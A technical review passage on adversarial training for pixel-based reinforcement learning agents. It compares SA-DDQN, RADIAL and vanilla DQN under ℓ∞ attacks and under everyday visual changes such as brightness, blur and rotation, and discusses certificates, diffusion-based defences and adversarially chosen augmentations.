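These tests used one simulated task, and the simulator supplied exact masks for the altered images. *Semantics-to-Contact* (Qiao, Ouyang et al., 2026) applies reinforcement learning to six contact tasks on a real robot, such as plugging in a USB connector. A pretrained vision-language model first finds the target in the room camera's image, and depth measurements guide the arm towards it. A policy trained with reward and human corrections then makes the final movements, using force readings and wrist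 cameras. During training, software replaces the background, while a segmentation model keeps the robot and objects visible. Qiao and colleagues report high success with new backgrounds and lighting, where competing methods almost always failed. However, the room camera stays in one position, and moving it would require recalibration.

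## Adversarially trained agents under everyday visual changes

PAIR-VLA trains a policy to keep its actions the same when the background or clutter in an image changes. Adversarial training aims for similar consistency when each pixel changes by a tiny amount, in whatever pattern would mislead the agent most. Researchers developed it to defend against attackers who tamper with an agent's camera feed. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that adversarial training makes agents more fragile than ordinary, or "vanilla", training does under everyday changes such as a new lamp or a tilted camera.

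### The ℓp ball

The ℓp perturbation ball around an image s is the set

B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖_p ≤ ε}

where the norm ‖·‖_p measures how far apart two images are and ε is the radius. Most work on pixel-based agents uses p = ∞, for which the distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, scaled pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and set ε = 1/255, so each pixel can become one grey level lighter or darker.

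The Atari agents in these studies usually receive four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 pixel values, the format that *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes. If each value can stay the same or move one level up or down, the perturbation ball contains 3^28,224 images (a number with more than 13,000 digits), all of which would look the same to a person.

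Changes this small can ruin a vanilla agent's performance. Zhang and colleagues tested a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no actor and picks the action with the highest Q-value. In *Pong*, it scored 21, the maximum, on clean images and −21, the minimum, under attack. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in several small steps, each in the direction that most disturbs the agent's choice, and after each step brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original.

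### SA-DDQN: a penalty for the worst image nearby

The obvious defence is to put attacked images into the training data. When half of the training frames were under attack, DQN's clean score in *Pong* fell to 10.1 and its score under attack was still −21. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary Q-learning loss on clean images and add a penalty. Korkmaz's papers refer to the resulting agent as SA-DDQN, because it builds on a variant known as double DQN. For each image s in a batch, training does three things:

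1. It finds the action a\* with the highest Q-value.
2. It searches the ball for the image ŝ in which another action comes closest to overtaking a\*, or beats it by the most.
3. It adds the penalty

R = max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

where c is a small positive constant. Suppose "up" is worth 10 and "down" 9 in the clean image, but somewhere in the ball "down" is worth 9.8 and "up" only 9.5. The penalty is 0.3, and the next update pushes the two values apart. Once "up" leads by at least c everywhere in the ball, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects training.

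PGD can search for the worst-case image but may miss it. Convex relaxation instead uses a simpler approximation of the network to calculate an upper bound on the worst case. SA-DDQN with convex relaxation scored 21 in *Pong* both with and without an attack. In *BankHeist*, it scored 1,235 without an attack and 1,232 with one, while vanilla DQN fell from 1,308 to 56. In *Freeway*, the protection lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 30.

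The penalty rests on a theorem. If r_max is the largest possible reward, the worst adversary can lower a state's value by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · r_max · D

where D is the largest difference (in total variation distance) between the policy's action probabilities for an image and for any other image in its ball. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802, although no state can be worth more than 100. A DQN either changes its action or doesn't, so D is 1 or 0. The bound therefore guarantees no loss if the agent never changes its action and is useless otherwise, which is why the penalty concentrates on keeping the top action in place.

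### RADIAL: intervals instead of attacks

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, which uses interval bound propagation to calculate a range for every Q-value. This method starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel x and passes the intervals through the network one layer at a time.

For example, a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ outputs 0.4 when x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2. If each input can change by up to ε = 0.1, the output can change by at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.9. If the next step sets negative numbers to zero, the interval becomes 0 to 0.9. After the last layer, each action has a lower bound Q_low and an upper bound Q_high. The true range is often narrower, because this method treats every neuron as able to reach its extreme independently of the others.

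If a is the action taken and y is any other action, RADIAL adds the loss

L_adv = Σ_y D_y · max(0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + D_y/2), where D_y = max(0, Q(a) − Q(y))

Suppose "up" is worth 10, with an interval from 8 to 12, and "down" is worth 6, with an interval from 4 to 8.5. Then D_y is 4, the bracketed term is 8.5 − 8 + 2 = 2.5, and the loss is 10. If "down" were worth 9.9, D_y would be 0.1 and the overlap would hardly matter, because confusing two nearly equal actions barely reduces the return.

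RADIAL and SA-DDQN were both trained at a radius of 1/255, but RADIAL was more robust to stronger attacks. In *RoadRunner*, RADIAL scored 39,560 points under attacks with a radius of 3/255, compared with 20,170 for SA-DDQN.

### What a certificate promises

If the lower bound for the chosen action is above the upper bounds for all the others, no image in the ball can change the agent's choice, which gives a per-step certificate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SA-DDQN had this certificate for every action in *Pong* and *Freeway*, 98.4% of actions in *BankHeist* and 47.5% in *RoadRunner*.

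If every step in an episode is certified, an attacker within the ball cannot alter the episode, so the return is safe too. If 98.4% of steps are certified, an episode of 1,000 decisions has 16 in which an attack might succeed. One changed action can lead to game states that the original episode never reached, and the certificates for that episode don't cover them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a "certified reward" is impossible for most tasks.

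Oikarinen and colleagues propose a stricter test. At each step, the agent takes the action with the lowest Q-value among those the intervals leave possible, as if an attacker had forced it. In their *RoadRunner* experiments, SA-DDQN had certificates for 60.2% of its actions but scored 0 on this test.

A certificate also doesn't show that the action is good. A policy that presses the same button for every image has a perfect certification rate. After a background change, one could compute a new certificate around the new image, but it would guarantee only that the agent's action stays the same for nearby images, whether or not that action is good.

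### How far everyday changes fall outside the ball

Both methods trained agents with a radius of one grey level, and RADIAL's main tests used radii of up to five. The table compares these radii with some visual changes. The grey levels for these changes are invented, except for the settings from Korkmaz's study.

| Change | Example | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Training radius | 1/255 | 1 level |
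| Largest test radius for RADIAL | 5/255 | 5 levels |
| Brightness | every pixel gains 20 | 20 levels |
| Brightness and contrast, as in Korkmaz's *BankHeist* test | 100 becomes 1.2 × 100 + 40 = 160 | 60 levels |
| Shift by one pixel | edge between areas of 50 and 200 | 150 levels |
| One-tenth video over the old background | 50 becomes 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 250 = 70 | 20 levels |
| New background | 0 becomes 200 | 200 levels |

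A one-pixel shift stays inside the training ball only if neighbouring pixels along the direction of the shift never differ by more than one level, and such an image would be almost featureless. In the row with one-tenth video, the new image would stay in the ball only if the video's weight were below 0.005. In the Distracting Control Suite, a weight of less than 0.1 was enough to halve the best agents' scores.

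Simply training with a larger ℓ∞ radius is a problem because a radius large enough to cover ordinary changes in brightness can also allow images that lack the information the agent needs. Suppose the ball in *Pong* is 50 levels brighter than the background. With a radius of 25/255, an attacker can darken the ball by 25 levels and brighten another spot by 25, so the two spots look the same. The attacker could produce the same image if the ball were at the other spot, and no policy can respond correctly to both cases. Brightening the entire image by 25 levels, however, leaves the ball as distinct as before.

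### Korkmaz's tests on Atari games

Korkmaz altered the images in six ways:

- brightness and contrast, which turn each pixel value s into αs + β;
- median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood;
- rotation, by 1.4 degrees in *BankHeist* and 3 degrees in *Pong*;
- a shift of one or two pixels;
- a perspective change that moves the corners of the image by up to three pixels;
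- artefacts from image compression.

None of these puts a new background behind the game. They are closest to the filters in *KAGE-Bench* and to very small camera movements. Each result comes from ten runs, and the measure is the impact

I = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means no damage and 1 means total failure. In *Pong*, compression lowered the vanilla agent's score from 21 to −19.4, which gives an impact of 40.4/42 = 0.962.

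Vanilla agents did very badly under simple visual changes in the five games that Korkmaz tested, so any advantage they have over adversarially trained agents doesn't make them robust. In *JamesBond*, shifting the image by one pixel had an impact of 0.87, compared with 0.45 for the standard Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses knowledge of the agent's network to find a small harmful perturbation. The simple changes often did about as much damage as this attack, or more, while staying closer to the original image on a measure of perceptual similarity.

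Korkmaz then applied the same settings to SA-DDQN and RADIAL in two of the games:

| Change | *BankHeist*: SA-DDQN / RADIAL / vanilla | *Pong*: SA-DDQN / RADIAL / vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 / 0.959 / 0.971 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 / 1.0 / 0.984 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.992 / 1.0 / 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 / 0.985 / 0.983 | 0.805 / 0.901 / 1.0 |
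| Rotation | 1.0 / 0.992 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.989 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |

These numbers don't support the claim that vanilla training is more robust. Of the 36 impacts, 32 are above 0.95, so nearly every agent failed almost completely and the table can't be used to rank them. The other four all belong to adversarially trained agents. Blur in *BankHeist* had the opposite effect to the one claimed, destroying the vanilla agent's performance while barely affecting SA-DDQN's.

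Korkmaz notes that the settings were not tuned to hurt adversarial training. This makes the failures of SA-DDQN and RADIAL more telling, but it doesn't make them worse than the vanilla agent's failures.

### The case from varying the strength

A better comparison needs visual changes mild enough that some agents still perform well. Korkmaz gradually varies brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. With brightness offsets β from 3.1 to 20, the impact was close to 1 for the adversarially trained policy and negligible for the vanilla one. Korkmaz reports that vanilla policies were more robust across a wide range of settings, and these sweeps are the main evidence for that claim.

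The offsets are presumably in grey levels, since values used elsewhere in the study, such as β = 40, would be meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1. An offset of 3.1 is then just outside SA-DDQN's training ball but inside the ball of radius 5/255 that Oikarinen and colleagues had already tested with PGD. In *Pong*, SA-DDQN kept a perfect score of 21 at 3/255 but fell to −19.75 at 5/255, so a sudden collapse just beyond 3 levels is plausible. In *BankHeist*, it still scored 1,130 at 5/255, compared with 1,238 on clean images. If an offset of 3.1 also made it fail there, PGD had missed one of the simplest perturbations in the ball. This is possible because PGD searches for any change of action, not the most damaging one.

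The vanilla policy withstood offsets of 20, but an offset of 40 combined with higher contrast destroyed its performance in both *BankHeist* and *Pong*.

The standard errors may understate the uncertainty. If the ten runs are ten episodes played by one trained agent per method, the standard errors leave out differences between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained some of their agents at least 15 times for this reason.

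A different experiment shows no such fragility. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO with and without RADIAL on 200 levels of three Procgen games and tested the agents on the full range of levels. On images without attacks, the average scores were:

| Game | PPO, training levels / all levels | PPO with RADIAL, training levels / all levels |
|---|---|---|
| *FruitBot* | 30.20 / 26.09 | 28.03 / 26.08 |
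| *CoinRun* | 8.31 / 6.65 | 7.12 / 6.66 |
| *Jumper* | 8.69 / 4.22 | 6.59 / 3.85 |

RADIAL narrowed the gap between scores on the training levels and scores on the full range of levels in all three games, but only because it scored lower on the training levels. On the full range it scored the same in two games and slightly lower in the third, so adversarial training neither helped nor clearly hurt the agents' ability to cope with new levels. This is weak evidence about visual changes alone, because the levels also differ in layout.

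### Why brightness might hurt a protected agent

Korkmaz's explanation is that the Carlini–Wagner attack mainly adds high spatial frequencies (fine detail), so training against such perturbations might teach an agent to rely on low ones (broad areas of light and dark). A change in brightness would then hurt the agent's performance more.

For example, suppose a feature is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ of two neighbouring pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can change the feature by up to ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). A brightness offset of β changes it by β|w₁ + w₂|.

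- A vanilla agent might learn the weights (5, −5), which respond to an edge. An attack with ε = 1 changes the feature by 10, and an offset of 20 changes it by 0.
- An adversarially trained agent might learn (1, 1), which responds to overall brightness. The same attack changes the feature by 2, and the same offset changes it by 40.

The second agent is five times as stable inside the ball and far more sensitive to brightness.

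An earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), calculated the smallest perturbations that changed the actions chosen by vanilla and SA-DDQN agents in *RoadRunner*, *BankHeist* and *Freeway*, then used a Fourier transform to measure the perturbations' energy at each frequency. The perturbations for SA-DDQN were concentrated at lower frequencies. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that SA-DDQN became *more* sensitive to low frequencies. Training could produce the same result by removing weaknesses at high frequencies without worsening those at low frequencies.

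All of these perturbations were smaller than 1/255, and Korkmaz concludes that they overcame SA-DDQN's certified defence. A valid certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the certified bound changes the agent's action, so the frames where the action changed must have lacked one.

The blur results give mixed support to the frequency account. Blur removes fine detail, so an agent that relies on broad patterns should tolerate it, as SA-DDQN did in *BankHeist*. But blur had an impact of 0.985 on RADIAL in the same test, and compression, which also weakens high frequencies, had an impact of 0.960 on SA-DDQN.

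The 2021 study also mapped which pixels matter. It set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much value the agent would lose by taking the action it then preferred:

K(i, j) = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a′)

where a\* is the best action for the original image and a′ is the best action for the image without pixel (i, j). In *RoadRunner*, the vanilla agent was sensitive to pixels in an area that the player can't even visit, a clear case of dependence on irrelevant scenery. SA-DDQN was sensitive to a different part of the image, a single column. In *BankHeist*, both agents were sensitive to a similar area around the fuel gauge, which does matter in the game.

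SA-DDQN's sensitivity was also concentrated in fewer pixels. Korkmaz measures this with a ratio that equals √n if n pixels matter equally and the rest not at all. In *Pong*, the ratio fell from 49.8 to 1.95, equivalent to a drop from about 2,480 pixels to about 4. An agent that depends on so few pixels could fail if a shift or rotation moves them, but the maps don't test this. The maps also involve a very different change from an ℓ∞ perturbation, since a white pixel that turns black changes by 255 levels.

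*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) found that adversarially trained and vanilla policies share some directions of high sensitivity, meaning patterns of change that harm both. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) found that SA-DDQN's strongest sensitivities lay in different places from the vanilla agent's and, in *RoadRunner* and *Freeway*, varied much more from one moment to the next. These findings are compatible because a perturbation can harm an agent without being the one it is most sensitive to. The 2024 study repeats the conclusion about everyday changes but adds no new game scores to support it.

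### Replies and newer defences

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a reply, though it tests a different kind of defence. It credits Korkmaz with identifying the limits of the ℓp ball, but argues that simple changes like rotation are either obvious to a person or removable. To remove such changes, a defence called DP-DQN uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by gradually removing noise. The model uses recent frames to reconstruct what the agent should be seeing, and a cautious policy then acts on the result.

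In *Freeway*, where an undisturbed vanilla DQN scores 34.1, DP-DQN had these results:

| Change | Score | Steps with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, radius 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% |

DP-DQN kept most of its score, although the rotation and the shift changed many more of its actions than PGD did. An agent can apparently make many wrong moves in *Freeway* and still score well, so the same defence might do worse in a game where wrong moves lower the score more. The comparison doesn't test Korkmaz's claim, because it includes neither SA-DDQN nor a vanilla agent under the same rotation and shift. A new background would be a harder test for DP-DQN, since the diffusion model would have to replace unfamiliar scenery with scenery from its training data.

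Most newer defences still target small perturbations. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) introduces CAR-DQN and tests it on clean Atari images and under attacks like PGD. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026) sorts the field into methods that add a penalty to the training loss and methods that train on episodes where an adversary alters the agent's observations.

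*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (November 2026) extends adversarial training to vision-language-action models. It fine-tunes a policy's visual encoder against attacks on some tasks, then builds an update from the weight changes and applies it to the encoder of a policy for another task. The rest of that policy stays the same, so comparing the policy with and without the update would be an unusually clean test of how adversarial training affects performance under everyday visual changes.

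Oikarinen and colleagues state that their method, RADIAL, does not address changing environment conditions. They also warn that terms like "certified defense" can mislead people outside the field.

### No direct comparison with the other remedies

No published test appears to compare adversarially trained agents with agents that use strong augmentation, contrastive learning or bisimulation under the same visual changes. Even recent comparisons, such as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), report no results for adversarially trained agents. That paper evaluates SVEA, SGQN, SRM, CURL and PIE-G on robotic-hand tasks with new colours, videos and camera views.

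Scores from separate studies can't fill the gap. Korkmaz's agents play Atari games from greyscale images and choose among a few buttons. Most agents in the augmentation and bisimulation studies control simulated bodies from colour images by applying continuous forces. Small errors have different effects in the two settings because a DQN's action stays the same until another action has the highest Q-value, whereas a continuous action can change slightly with every change in the image.

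Korkmaz alters the entire image, while the Control Suite tests often replace only the background. The scores also have different zero points, since an impact of 1 means the agent got the lowest possible score, while a return of 0 on the Control Suite means it earned no reward.

Adversarial training has produced results in continuous control, but not from images. Zhang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues both ran their MuJoCo experiments on state measurements. For a simulated humanoid, adversarial training with convex relaxation raised PPO's return without attacks from 5,271 to 6,401. This suggests that smoother policies can perform better, but it doesn't show how they would handle unfamiliar images.

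A fair test would use one algorithm and one set of image-based tasks, switch adversarial training and strong augmentation on and off separately, and vary the strength of each visual change. It would also include several training runs per agent and report scores on unaltered images alongside the drops in score under each change.

### Adversarially chosen augmentations

Adversarial training looks for the worst case among changes that rarely occur by themselves. Data augmentation uses more realistic changes but picks them at random. One can combine the two by searching for the worst case among realistic changes. If τ(s, ν) is an altered version of image s with settings ν, training minimizes

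average over s of [ max over ν of L(τ(s, ν)) ]

where L is the agent's loss and the search covers only a permitted range of settings. Random augmentation would replace the maximum with an average.

For brightness, ν is a single number. If offsets from −20 to 20 are allowed, a program can try all 41 whole numbers and train on the one with the highest loss, whereas an attack on the pixels must search 28,224 dimensions. No offset can erase the ball in *Pong* unless pixels reach pure black or white.

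Interval bounds can be tighter if they treat an offset as one number shared by all pixels. With a separate offset of up to 20 levels for each pixel, the edge feature with weights (5, −5) can change by up to 20 × (5 + 5) = 200. A shared offset doesn't change the feature at all, because the two weights cancel. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that future work extend RADIAL to rotations and to changes in colour and brightness.

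*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops the approach for deep networks in general. Its method trains networks against "models of natural variation", which describe how images change with a nuisance factor, and learns such a model from data if none exists. This removes some of the guesswork from augmentation, but whether it helps reinforcement learning agents is still an open question.

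Reinforcement learning adds at least two difficulties, one of which is keeping the training targets stable. SVEA does this by computing them from clean images, and SA-DDQN also computes its ordinary loss on clean images. An agent trained with adversarially chosen augmentations should probably compute its targets from clean images too.

A search for the worst case also tends to select changes that destroy information. With random overlay, the loss is likely to be highest when the overlaid photograph covers the whole image, and the agent can learn nothing from such an example. The designer therefore has to limit the strength of each change. The designer also still has to guess which kinds of change to include, because training against the worst brightness does not necessarily prepare an agent for a new background.
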